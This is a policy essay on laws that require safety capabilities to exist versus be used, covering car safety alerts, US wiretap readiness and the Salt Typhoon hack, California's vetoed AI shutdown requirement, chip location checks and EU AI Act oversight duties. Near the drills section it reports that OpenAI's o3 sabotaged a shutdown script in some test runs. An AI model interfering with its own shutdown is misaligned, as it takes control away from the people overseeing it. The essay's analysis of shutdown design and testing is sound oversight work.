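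A safety feature that turns itself back on every time the car starts takes more effort to keep off. Suppose the alerts annoy a driver by an amount *a* on each trip, after allowing for any benefit, and switching them off takes effort *s*. If the car remembers the setting for *N* trips, switching them off is worthwhile when *Na* > *s*, but if they return at every start, it is worthwhile only when *a* > *s*. A driver who finds the alerts as annoying as two seconds of effort, and needs ten seconds to reach the right menu, would permanently switch off a system that remembers the setting but put up with one that doesn't. A driver who finds the alerts unbearable will switch them off on every trip, and may come to do so out of habit.

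The best figures on which safety features drivers leave on come from cars that keep the setting from one drive to the next. For *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (2024), Cox, Reagan and Cicchino sent observers to dealerships around Washington, DC, to check the settings of cars that owners had brought in for service.

| System | Share switched on |
|---|---|
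| Automatic emergency braking | 93% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 70% |
| Audible speed warning, where available | 14% |

In a similar study in 2016, only 51% of cars had their lane systems on. Cox and colleagues think use may have risen because the systems are better designed and more of them steer the car back into its lane instead of only warning the driver. Drivers also left lane systems on more often when switching them off required going through a settings menu rather than pressing one button. The inertia argument predicts this, but the cars also differed in other ways.

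The 14% figure is hard to reconcile with a survey in which more than 60% of US drivers said they would accept audible and visual speed warnings. The survey is cited in *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group. Some drivers may have overstated their tolerance, but others may never have turned on the sound, which was an optional addition to the visual warning. In IIHS's draft test, the tester therefore checks the default by switching ISA off, restarting the car and seeing whether it has come back on.

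The European Commission's *Can manufacturers include control functions in a product*, which is guidance on energy-efficient appliances, takes a milder approach. It considers products that need a certain function to comply with the rules but leave the factory with it disabled. The function is supposed to be active and working. If users can turn it off, the product should at least prompt them at first use to choose whether they want it, and turning it off should take a well-defined step. Resetting the product must restore the factory settings. The guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't call for the function to turn back on each time the appliance starts. That seems reasonable for an appliance timer, since leaving it off only wastes some energy.

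### Great Britain's decision

Britain left the EU before these car rules took effect, so they apply in Northern Ireland but not in Great Britain. In July 2026 the British government decided to require 18 of the technologies in new mass-produced vehicles, according to the Department for Transport's *Mandating vehicle safety technologies in GB type approval* (2026). They include ISA, emergency braking, lane keeping, drowsiness warnings, crash data recorders and some stricter crash tests. New types of vehicle will have to comply 12 months after the legislation comes into force.

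The government left out a nineteenth item, a standard connection that makes it easier to install an alcohol interlock, which is a breath tester that stops a drunk driver from starting the car. Road Safety GB's *Government confirms plan to mandate new vehicle safety technologies* (2026) reports that the government concluded the connection alone would bring little benefit because Britain has no general policy for using interlocks. One could argue for requiring the connection anyway, since it is probably cheap to build in and difficult to add to millions of cars later.

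The government has not yet decided who must keep the 18 technologies it chose in working order. The Department for Transport warned during its consultation that owners may disable, remove or fail to repair features after sale, and asked whether the law should eventually require upkeep. Many respondents wanted to rely on existing checks such as the MOT, Britain's periodic roadworthiness test, according to BVRLA's *Vehicle safety plans confirmed* (2026). An MOT could find a broken camera, but it would not show whether the driver switches ISA off every morning.

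### Objections to compelled use

Many people object to compulsion itself, whatever the device. In a 1978 national survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection by two to one over policies that force people to wear belts. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that over 80% of people in a more recent IIHS study favoured stronger belt reminders, but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock. The argument that adults may take risks with their own lives is strongest when the driver is alone. It is weaker with passengers, because a crash throws an unbelted person in the back into the front seats. One Japanese study found that this raised the risk of death for belted people in front nearly fivefold. An earlier study estimated an increase of about 4% across all crashes and 30% in severe frontal ones, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Autonomy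 is a poor objection to ISA because speeding endangers strangers, although ISA is much easier to refuse than the 1974 interlock was.

Drivers have better grounds to complain when the device is wrong. Thatcham Research, a British non-profit, drove three cars for about 4,500 miles and scored their speed-limit readings in two ways (Salisbury, 2026, *Thatcham Research Calls for ISA Testing Reform*). The worst car showed the right limit for 91.3% of the distance, which is the measure EU approval uses, but at only 74.3% of the points where the limit changed. The best car scored 98.4% and 90.3%. Some systems displayed limits that do not exist on British roads, such as 100 mph.

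Scores by distance are higher because a long stretch at one speed limit counts for many miles but involves only one reading. Suppose a car covers 100 miles with 40 changes of limit, misreads ten of them and takes half a mile to correct each mistake. It is right for 95% of the distance but at only 75% of the changes. Drivers are likely to notice how often the system is wrong, since each mistake can produce a false alert. Three cars cannot represent the whole market, but they show that a system can score well by distance and still make frequent mistakes.

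People also find workarounds when they are forced to use a safety feature. A columnist in Automotive Fleet predicted that drivers would find "one of the 47 ways" to defeat the interlock, and the later figures suggest that many did. A device can check only what its sensor measures. The early buzzer checked whether someone had pulled out the belt, so a driver could fool it by knotting the belt to keep it out. A police officer looking through the windscreen is harder to fool this way, but sees each driver only occasionally.

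Another objection is *risk compensation*, the idea that people who feel safer take more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that US car safety standards had not reduced total road deaths, because more dangerous driving had offset the protection, partly by killing more pedestrians. Belts could in principle have the same effect, but if a belt cuts the risk of dying in a crash by 45%, a driver would need about 82% more crashes of the same severity to cancel the benefit (1 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 1.82). A much smaller increase would harm pedestrians, whom the belt does not protect. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested for risk compensation with data from US states in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). They found that higher belt use reduced deaths overall, though by less than NHTSA had estimated,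 and found no significant sign of more dangerous driving. Some compensation may still occur, but it does not seem large enough to cancel the benefit of belt laws.

### What decides whether compulsion lasts

The burden of each use seems to matter more than how strict the rule sounds. State laws require drivers to buckle up, as the interlock did, and add a fine. But the interlock required a belt even to idle the engine or move the car a few feet. Ford introduced a less intrusive reminder in its 2000 models, which Congress's ban allowed because Ford adopted it voluntarily. If the driver was still unbelted after about 65 seconds and the car was moving faster than 3 mph, a chime sounded for six seconds, paused for 30 and repeated for up to five minutes. People who buckled up at the start of a trip never heard it. By contrast, approval prompts in AI agents can interrupt careful and careless users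 alike.

The more a device can restrict drivers, the more its accuracy matters. If a seat-belt interlock wrongly refused one start in 1,000, someone who always wore a belt and started the car three times a day would be stranded about once a year. A wrong speed warning is only irritating, but it may come several times on one trip. If intelligent speed assistance is linked to cruise control, a wrong reading could also make the car brake or accelerate unexpectedly.

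People are also more likely to use a safety feature if they can see its benefit. Lane systems that steer the car are more popular than those that only beep, perhaps because the driver can feel the help. A seat belt does nothing noticeable on almost every trip, and in 1978 many people who did not wear one believed that belts were dangerous. Far fewer people believe that now, and the laws depend less on the threat of being stopped. In 2025, belt use was 91.9% in states where police can stop a driver for being unbelted, and 88.7% in the other states.

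## When is it right to require a capability and leave it unused?

A law may be right to require a safety feature without requiring its use when each use does harm. A wiretap invades the privacy of the target and of everyone who calls, and shutting down a popular AI model cuts off the people who rely on it. Powers like these are *reserve capabilities*, which the law requires to exist but which should stay unused until a defined condition arises. A seat belt, by contrast, protects people on every trip, so a law that requires cars to have belts but doesn't require people to wear them wastes most of the belts' value.

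### The case for a capability mandate alone

The strongest argument for requiring a capability without requiring its use is the harm that routine use would cause. If Congress made phone companies tap a certain number of lines each year, the country would get more surveillance and probably no more safety.

Lawmakers also cannot list in advance every situation in which they would want a capability used. They can require the capability now and leave the decision to use it to a judge or official who will know the facts. This matters especially for AI, because nobody has yet seen most of the emergencies that a shutdown is for.

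If a legislature waits until the need is obvious, the equipment may arrive years late, as with the longer cockpit voice recorders. Some features are impossible to add later. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot add a way to switch off other people's copies.

Finally, an unused capability can deter people, but only if they think that someone may use it and that they would suffer as a result. A smuggler may avoid a chip that could report its location. But smoke monitors did not detectably deter Surat's factories from polluting when bad readings had few consequences for them.

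Keeping an unused capability also carries risks. Anyone who breaks in can use it, and if nobody uses it, it may stop working without anyone noticing.

### Wiretap readiness in American law

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires phone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. The House committee's report on the bill, U.S. Congress' *103d Congress Rept. 103-827*, describes how the need arose. Federal law had let police tap phones with a court order since 1968 and had required companies to help since 1970. No court had decided whether companies also had to design their networks to make tapping possible. This hardly mattered on the old wired networks, because investigators could find a place to connect to the target's line.

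Mobile phones and services such as call forwarding made tapping harder. The FBI gave Congress details of 183 cases in which technology had obstructed surveillance. The largest group, 54 cases, involved mobile networks that lacked the capacity for all the taps police wanted.

CALEA requires carriers to be able to isolate a target's communications and the numbers on each call, and to deliver both to the police at another location, all without alerting the target or exposing other customers. It gives police no new authority to listen. The committee wanted to preserve a "narrowly focused capability" and meant the requirements to be both a floor and a ceiling.

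The U.S. Code's *Systems security and integrity* provision requires a court order or other lawful authorisation for interception at a carrier's switching premises, and an employee of the carrier must take part in activating it. Police therefore cannot switch on a tap remotely. Congress wanted taps to be possible on almost any line but used on very few. Federal and state judges authorise roughly 2,000 criminal wiretaps a year, in a country with hundreds of millions of phones.

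The law also shows how expensive retrofitting equipment is. Carriers had four years to comply and could ask for two more. Congress authorised $500 million to modify existing equipment, and any that the government did not pay to modify counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or substantially upgraded it. Carriers had to pay to make new equipment compliant.

The committee seems to have understood that the capability could make a network less secure. It exempted the private networks that banks use for cash machines and transfers, partly because there were "good reasons for keeping them as closed as possible".

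### What the Salt Typhoon hackers reached

In 2024, US investigators found that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had broken into American telecommunications companies. It breached at least nine, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). That November, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, said in a joint statement (FBI and CISA, 2024) that the hackers had stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mainly in government or politics. They had also copied information covered by court-ordered police requests. Such information could reveal to a foreign intelligence service which of its agents the FBI was watching.

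The evidence that CALEA let the hackers in is weak. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) quotes a senior FBI official as saying that the hackers reached the wiretap systems but had not necessarily entered through them in every case. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. They would probably have obtained call records without CALEA, since companies keep these for billing. But the wiretap systems contained other information worth stealing once the hackers were inside.

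Repealing CALEA would not have removed this target entirely. Police would still have wanted wiretaps, and companies would have had to keep some record of whom they were tapping. The committee noted in 1994 that police and phone companies had settled technical problems case by case, without public knowledge or oversight from Congress. Separate private arrangements might have been harder to attack all at once, but nobody outside the companies would have known how well they protected the records.

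An earlier case in Greece is better evidence about a truly idle capability. In 2004 and 2005, intruders tapped about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's. Vassilis Prevelakis and Diomidis Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* (2007) that the network's switches contained interception software, but Vodafone had not bought the companion system for managing lawful taps. The intruders activated the software with their own code. Because Vodafone wasn't using the software, it had no routine that would have shown someone else using it.

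### A duty to have the capability and a smaller duty to protect it

After Salt Typhoon, US regulators disagreed about how much protection CALEA requires. In January 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that carriers had to secure their networks against all unlawful interception. It said they were unlikely to do this without basic measures such as changing default passwords and requiring more than one proof of identity at login. The measures had to cover the whole company, because an intruder can enter through an office computer and move from there to the wiretap system.

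Under new leadership, the FCC withdrew the ruling that November. Its *Protecting the Nation’s Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025) explains that the statute mentions only interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and that the FCC now reads "interception" as covering live communications but not stored data. The FCC also thought the ruling too vague for carriers to know which weaknesses to fix first, and preferred to rely on improvements carriers had agreed to make voluntarily, including faster repair of known flaws.

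The legal argument is reasonable, since the words about switching premises are in the statute. But if it is right, Congress required carriers to have a dangerous capability and gave them only a narrow duty to guard it. At the two companies the FBI described, the hackers began outside the wiretap system. The FCC itself says the attackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, argued that voluntary promises could not ensure that the weakest carriers would improve. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025) had urged the FCC to keep the ruling.

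In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, decided in *Federal Communications Commission—Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the withdrawal counts as a rule that the FCC had to submit to Congress, which could then vote to overturn it. In September a bipartisan group of senators proposed security practices with independent certification, but *Senators propose voluntary telecom security framework after Salt Typhoon hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the scheme as voluntary.

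Gallagher reports that a study commissioned by CISA warned of "major structural vulnerabilities" in phone networks in June 2022, and that the agency kept the study from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden says that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks, but it is hard to know whether he is right. One weakness described in the study, in an old protocol called SS7, helped the hackers with early reconnaissance, but former officials say the hackers did not use it to get in.

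### Shutting down an AI model

California nearly required a reserve capability for AI in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before training one, a developer would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a *full shutdown*, which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled, including modified versions. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop customers' models.

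The bill let the developer decide whether to shut the model down, but required it to write down in detail the conditions under which it would do so. The developer also had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. State officials could not shut the model down themselves, although the attorney general could have sued over violations and asked a court for an injunction.

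Letting the developer decide when to shut down its model has advantages. Its engineers would see the warning signs first, and a switch controlled by the government might be hacked or used to silence a service. But a shutdown would lose the developer revenue and customers, so it might set conditions that are almost never met or wait too long for proof. A better rule would have required the developer to name a person with authority to act on incomplete evidence, and to plan smaller steps, such as cutting off the model's internet access.

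The shutdown requirement covered only copies under the developer's control. This was a concession to companies that publish their models' weights, since they could not shut down copies on other people's computers. The shutdown would therefore not have reached those copies in an emergency.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that this could give the public a false sense of security.

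California's next law on advanced models, SB 53 of 2025, has no shutdown requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers how they respond to serious incidents, and they must report such incidents to the state. They can choose to include a shutdown plan in the framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also relies on safety plans and incident reports. The EU AI Act requires a "stop" button or similar procedure for high-risk AI systems, but not for the underlying models.

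### Chips that can show where they are

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers try to get around them. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some way to show that nobody has diverted them. The options include inspections, company statements and electronic "pings", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

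One kind of ping works by timing. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds has come from at most about 1,000 km away:

10 × 200 ÷ 2 = 1,000

That is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shanghai. Slow connections can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make it look much nearer without extracting the chip's key and putting it in another device.

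The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. Nvidia is the leading maker of AI chips and a member of the association. It put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account.

The bill has moved slowly since its introduction in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July it was expected to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill (Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Congress was still negotiating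 in mid-November and expected to publish a final text in December (Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

As introduced in the Senate, the bill gave exporters 180 days to add location checks. It also required them to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place or showed signs of tampering, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. The House committee's version gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman suspects industry pressure, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee credited "industry feedback" in a statement for improving the bill.

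The House version's main clause calls for a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip. Like "capable" in the first ALERT Act, "enables" does not require anyone to verify. Commerce would choose the method and would need only one. If it chose periodic inspections, someone would at least have to visit, although Rehman points out that predictable visits give smugglers time to hide the evidence. If it chose pings, it would still need to specify who sends them, how often, and what happens when a chip doesn't respond.

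The case for leaving a capability unused is much weaker for chip location checks than for wiretaps. A ping reveals little beyond a chip's rough location and doesn't stop the chip from working. Since routine checks do so little harm, Congress could reasonably require the checks themselves as well as the capability to perform them. A switch that disabled chips remotely would be different, because one mistake or break-in could stop hospitals and businesses in many countries at once.

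### When a reserve becomes neglect

From outside, a capability that someone is deliberately holding back looks the same as one that everyone has forgotten. To tell them apart, an inspector can ask who can use the capability, what would make them use it, what stops anyone else from using it, and when they last tested it.

| Capability | Who may trigger it? | On what evidence? | Must anyone test it? |
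|---|---|---|---|
| Wiretaps under CALEA | A judge or other lawful authority, then a carrier's employee | Usually probable cause, for criminal wiretaps | No regular drill |
| Full shutdown under SB 1047 (vetoed) | The developer, or a cluster operator for customers' models | Conditions the developer wrote | Yearly review and audit, but no drill |
| Chip location under the House bill | Depends on the method Commerce chooses | None needed for a routine check | Left to Commerce |

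CALEA does well on the first two questions. Real wiretaps also in effect test the capability, because investigators will complain if they receive nothing. An AI shutdown capability has no such everyday use, so it could fail without anyone noticing, as the Army helicopters' transponders did.

Suppose a shutdown system breaks without warning once every two years on average, perhaps because engineers move a model to new servers and forget to connect them. Suppose also that each test finds any fault and staff repair it at once. If the last test was *t* years ago, the chance that the system is now broken is 1 − e^(−t/2). The table averages this chance over the time between tests, except in the last row.

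| Testing | Chance that the shutdown fails when someone needs it |
|---|---|
| Every month | 2% |
| Every three months | 6% |
| Every year | 21% |
| Never, five years after installation | 92% |

An untested capability can be worse than none. Suppose an emergency has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a working shutdown system would prevent $500 million of harm, for an average benefit of $10 million a year. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year that someone misuses the system and causes $800 million of harm, an average of $4 million a year. With monthly tests, the system is worth about $5.8 million a year before the cost of testing. After five years without a test, its expected benefit has fallen to about $0.8 million a year, so it does about $3.2 million more harm than good a year.

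These figures are invented, and they assume that an intruder could still do harm with a broken shutdown system. That will not always be true, but an intruder can choose when to act and repair the system first. In Greece, the intruders supplied the missing software themselves.

Drills can be dangerous too. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reported in 2001 that accidents during training or testing with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 seafarers in ten years. An AI developer could limit the risk of a drill by stopping a training run that it can resume from a saved copy, or by shutting down a small share of its servers and checking that customers' backup arrangements work. American nuclear plants typically start each emergency diesel generator about once a month without waiting for a power cut.

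An AI drill should also check that the model cannot interfere with the shutdown. In experiments Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The script was on a computer the model could control, so a real shutdown should work from a system the model cannot access.

### Privacy and security replies to more use

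If idle systems decay, one could argue that governments should use them more. Privacy advocates can reply that with wiretaps the use is itself the harm, and that powers tend to expand once the equipment exists. CALEA's history gives some support to the claim about expansion. In 1994 the House committee said that internet service providers did not have to build in wiretaps, but in 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary phone network, because calls were moving to the internet.

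The security argument against more use is that it means more staff with passwords and more connections for an intruder to exploit. Police agencies have also long wanted access to encrypted messages. CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt a message only if the carrier supplied the encryption and can undo it. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson, Steven Bellovin and colleagues argued that a general means of access for police would make systems more complex and create concentrated targets for attackers. Salt Typhoon has made that argument harder to dismiss.

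Supporters of chip tracking answer the privacy objection by keeping the capability narrow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that ping-based checks protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. That is plausible if the final design reveals only how far away the chip is. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that kill switches and hidden access in chips would be a gift to hackers. His objection is strong against a remote off switch but weaker against a signed reply that cannot change what the chip does.

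Both replies are compatible with drills. A carrier can test its wiretap system on one of its own phones, and check more often who has been using the system, without adding any surveillance of the public. FCC rules already require carriers to keep secure and accurate records of interceptions, authorised or not. Yet many of the systems that Salt Typhoon breached lacked proper logging of device activity, according to Nextgov.

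## Do AI laws require oversight features to exist or to be used?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires oversight features both to exist and to be used, but it is more specific about the features than about their use. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to *high-risk AI systems*. These are either systems for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or systems that are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of those products. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market, while the *deployer* uses it in a professional capacity. For software that ranks job applicants, the provider is the company that sells it and the deployer is an employer that uses it.

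### The EU AI Act, clause by clause

The table sorts the Act's main duties on logging and oversight by how far each one reaches along the steps from equipment to safety.

| Provision | Who must comply | What they must do | Step it reaches | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 12(1) | Provider | Build a system that can log events automatically | Installing | Capability mandate |
| Article 14(4) | Provider | Enable overseers to monitor, override and stop the system | Installing | Capability mandate |
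| Article 14(5) | Provider and deployer | Ensure that two people confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Reading, before acting | Use mandate, with exceptions |
| Articles 19 and 26(6) | Provider and deployer | Keep the logs they control for at least six months | Preserving | Use mandate, but only for storage |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign trained, competent people with authority to oversee the system | Staffing, before any reading | Mostly a capability mandate |
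| Article 26(5) | Deployer | Monitor the system, and report and suspend it if it may be dangerous | Reading and acting | Use mandate |
| Article 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs | Reading | Use mandate |

The European Commission's *Article 12* reproduces the official wording, which requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. This wording has the same weakness as "capable" in the first ALERT Act. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, and activeMind.legal's *Article 19* gives the same rule for providers. But none of these clauses expressly requires anyone to switch logging on. A deployer that switched it off would have no logs to keep, and could argue that it had not broken the rule about keeping them. A court would probably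 reject this argument, since "automatic" suggests that recording should not depend on anyone's choice.

Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. If an employer keeps logs for only six months and checks its hiring software for bias every January, it will find no records from the first half of the previous year.

Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) lists what overseers must be "enabled" to do: understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The override and the stop button are meant for use only when needed, so it would be unreasonable to require overseers to reject a set share of a system's answers. The Act also uses "enabled" for monitoring, which protects people only while someone is doing it.

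Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in a statute. A provider could perhaps make overseers aware of the bias with an on-screen warning, but an overseer could read the warning and still approve every output.

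The clearest requirement to use a safeguard applies to *remote biometric identification*, or recognising people at a distance, such as by comparing faces on camera with a database. Under Article 14(5), the deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Like the ignition interlock in 1974 cars, this rule allows the next step only after someone has used the safeguard.

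The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law deems it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are likely to be among the main users of such systems, so legislatures could exempt much of what the rule would otherwise cover. Article 26 still gives some protection when police use biometric identification on recorded material. They may not take a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on the system's output, so they need some other basis besides the match, but not necessarily a check by two people.

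For biometric identification, the logs must also identify the people who verified each match, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. An inspector could therefore confirm that two people took part, but the logs do not have to record how long they looked or how often they rejected a match.

The duties to monitor apply more widely. Deployers must monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using it. The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers to run a monitoring system that will "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse relevant data" on performance for as long as the AI system is in service.

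### What the text leaves open

None of these clauses names a person who must read the logs or sets a schedule for reading them. Article 12 lists the purposes that logs should serve, including monitoring by the provider and by the deployer. The deployer monitors the system according to the provider's instructions, and the provider analyses data that "may be provided by deployers", so in practice each could assume that the other was checking for problems. A hospital might expect the manufacturer to notice a rise in wrong diagnoses, while the manufacturer waited for the hospital to complain.

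The duty to suspend a dangerous system has a related weakness, because it applies only when the deployer has reason to think the system is dangerous. A deployer that rarely checks the system will rarely have such a reason. A regulator could argue that a log full of errors is reason enough, even if no one has read it. That seems the better interpretation, but no court has yet had to decide the question.

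Article 26 also treats a financial institution, such as a bank or insurer, as having met the duty to monitor if it complies with financial law on internal governance. Those rules can be demanding, but they concern the institution's arrangements and processes in general, so in principle a bank could satisfy them without anyone studying how its credit-scoring system treats applicants.

The Act also requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system, but it doesn't define "effectively". An inspector could check whether the overseer has training, authority and working controls or, more demandingly, whether the overseer notices the system's mistakes, or whether decisions turn out better with the overseer than without. An employer could easily pass the first test and fail the others. For example, a well-trained person who has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about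 14 seconds for each, even without breaks. Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers "the necessary support", which might include a manageable workload, but it sets no limit on the number of decisions per overseer.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) gives effective oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address. An inspector can test a stop button in a minute, but testing an overseer means observing a particular person, with a particular workload, long enough to see the system make mistakes.

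Sharma's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* offers some early signs of how deployers will respond, based on readiness assessments at about a dozen organisations. Teams tended to point to an organisational chart as evidence of human oversight. Most mid-sized companies had record-keeping policies, but often could not show that the policies covered their AI systems or that anyone knew how to retrieve the logs. When Sharma asked at what point they would suspend a system, teams often fell silent. Sharma is a consultant who carries out these assessments, so has some interest in finding gaps, and a dozen organisations cannot represent all deployers. The organisations were also preparing for rules that did not yet apply.

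### The case that the Act already requires use

Read together, the Act's clauses can arguably create quite specific duties to use oversight features, even though no clause states such a duty itself. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, and Article 13 requires those instructions to describe the oversight measures and, where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs. If the provider's instructions include a daily review of the system's alerts, a hospital using the system has a legal duty to carry it out.

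Article 72 supports the same reading. The provider's analysis must allow it to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, which include effective human oversight. A provider could hardly do this if it never found out whether anyone overrides its system. The Act's definitions, included in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describe post-market monitoring as activities to "collect and review experience" from use and identify any need for immediate correction. The European Commission's *Recital 155* gives a similar purpose. Recitals are not binding, but EU courts often interpret a law by its purpose, and the Court of Justice did something similar with thermal windows in diesel cars.

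This argument is convincing on whether the law requires any monitoring, since a deployer that monitored nothing, or a provider that analysed nothing, would break the law on almost any interpretation. It is less convincing on how much they must do. Providers write the instructions, and they may require few checks because customers may prefer a product that takes little staff time to supervise. A provider worried about liability might instead demand more checks than any customer will carry out, so that it can blame the customer later. The "relevant data" in Article 72 also need not include the logs, since a provider might rely on complaints and its own tests.

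Even if the objection is right, companies will have to decide what to do before a court confirms it. A cautious company will probably ask what an inspector could demand to see. A written procedure is much easier to produce than evidence that someone followed it, so if the duty to use a safeguard is uncertain, companies may write procedures that they don't follow.

### What the technical standards would add

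Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are writing them at the European Commission's request. If the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that a provider who follows it complies with the requirements it covers. Providers may also comply in other ways.

Two of the standards concern logging. ISO/IEC 24970 gives the international technical specification, and EN 18229-1 adapts it to the AI Act (Smith, *Two standards, one architecture*, 2026). A draft of the international standard, summarised in VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), called for logs of routine operation, automatic performance and safety checks, and interventions by human overseers. An inspector could use the intervention logs to calculate how often overseers disagree with the system. Under the draft,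 each organisation's governance rules would determine who may read, write or delete logs, but these permissions would not oblige anyone to read them.

The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes clauses on logging events that help providers with post-market monitoring and deployers with their own monitoring. It also covers protecting logs and continually reassessing what to log. But it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it could make logs more useful to an employer or hospital without doing much to ensure that anyone there reads them.

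Protecting a log does not make it complete. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes signed records of what AI coding agents do, but acknowledges that a valid signature does not show that the record includes every relevant fact. If a system never logged overrides, a protected log would still contain no information about them.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, EN 18229-3. According to the table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it has clauses on how much time an overseer has to react, on overload, and on cases where a person cannot technically intervene in real time. It distinguishes reviewing decisions afterwards, stepping in after an alert, and watching continuously. These clauses could do much to define effective oversight. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, which would go further than the Act's reference to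 awareness. For biometric identification, a clause on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs" suggests that the system would hold back a match until people had reviewed it. This would make it harder for a deployer to skip the two-person check, although two hurried reviewers could still approve every match.

These standards are not yet final. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the last draft stage by June 2026, according to Smith. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page refers to it as a 2026 standard but still lists the German version as a final draft. The two European drafts could also still change. The draft of EN 18229-1 went out for comment in May 2026, and DIN took comments on EN 18229-3 until 7 October.

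### Why there is no enforcement record yet

The duties on high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses and a year later for regulated products. Days before the first deadline, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Regulators therefore cannot yet fine a deployer under these rules for failing to assign an overseer, and no court has decided what effective oversight means.

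The delay is partly because the standards were late, as were many of the national authorities that will enforce the rules. Member states had until August 2025 to designate authorities, but Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number, including Ireland and Italy, had notified their official contact points by the time the amendment passed. If the duties had been enforced in 2026, companies would have had to follow incomplete guidance, and some countries would have had no regulator to supervise them. But the delay also lets deployers use these systems for at least another 16 months without a duty under the Act to oversee them.

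The provider's duty to analyse performance data under Article 72 seems, formally, to have applied since August 2026. The postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and Article 72 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III contains the rules that define high-risk systems and the requirements against which a provider must check its system, so Article 72 probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

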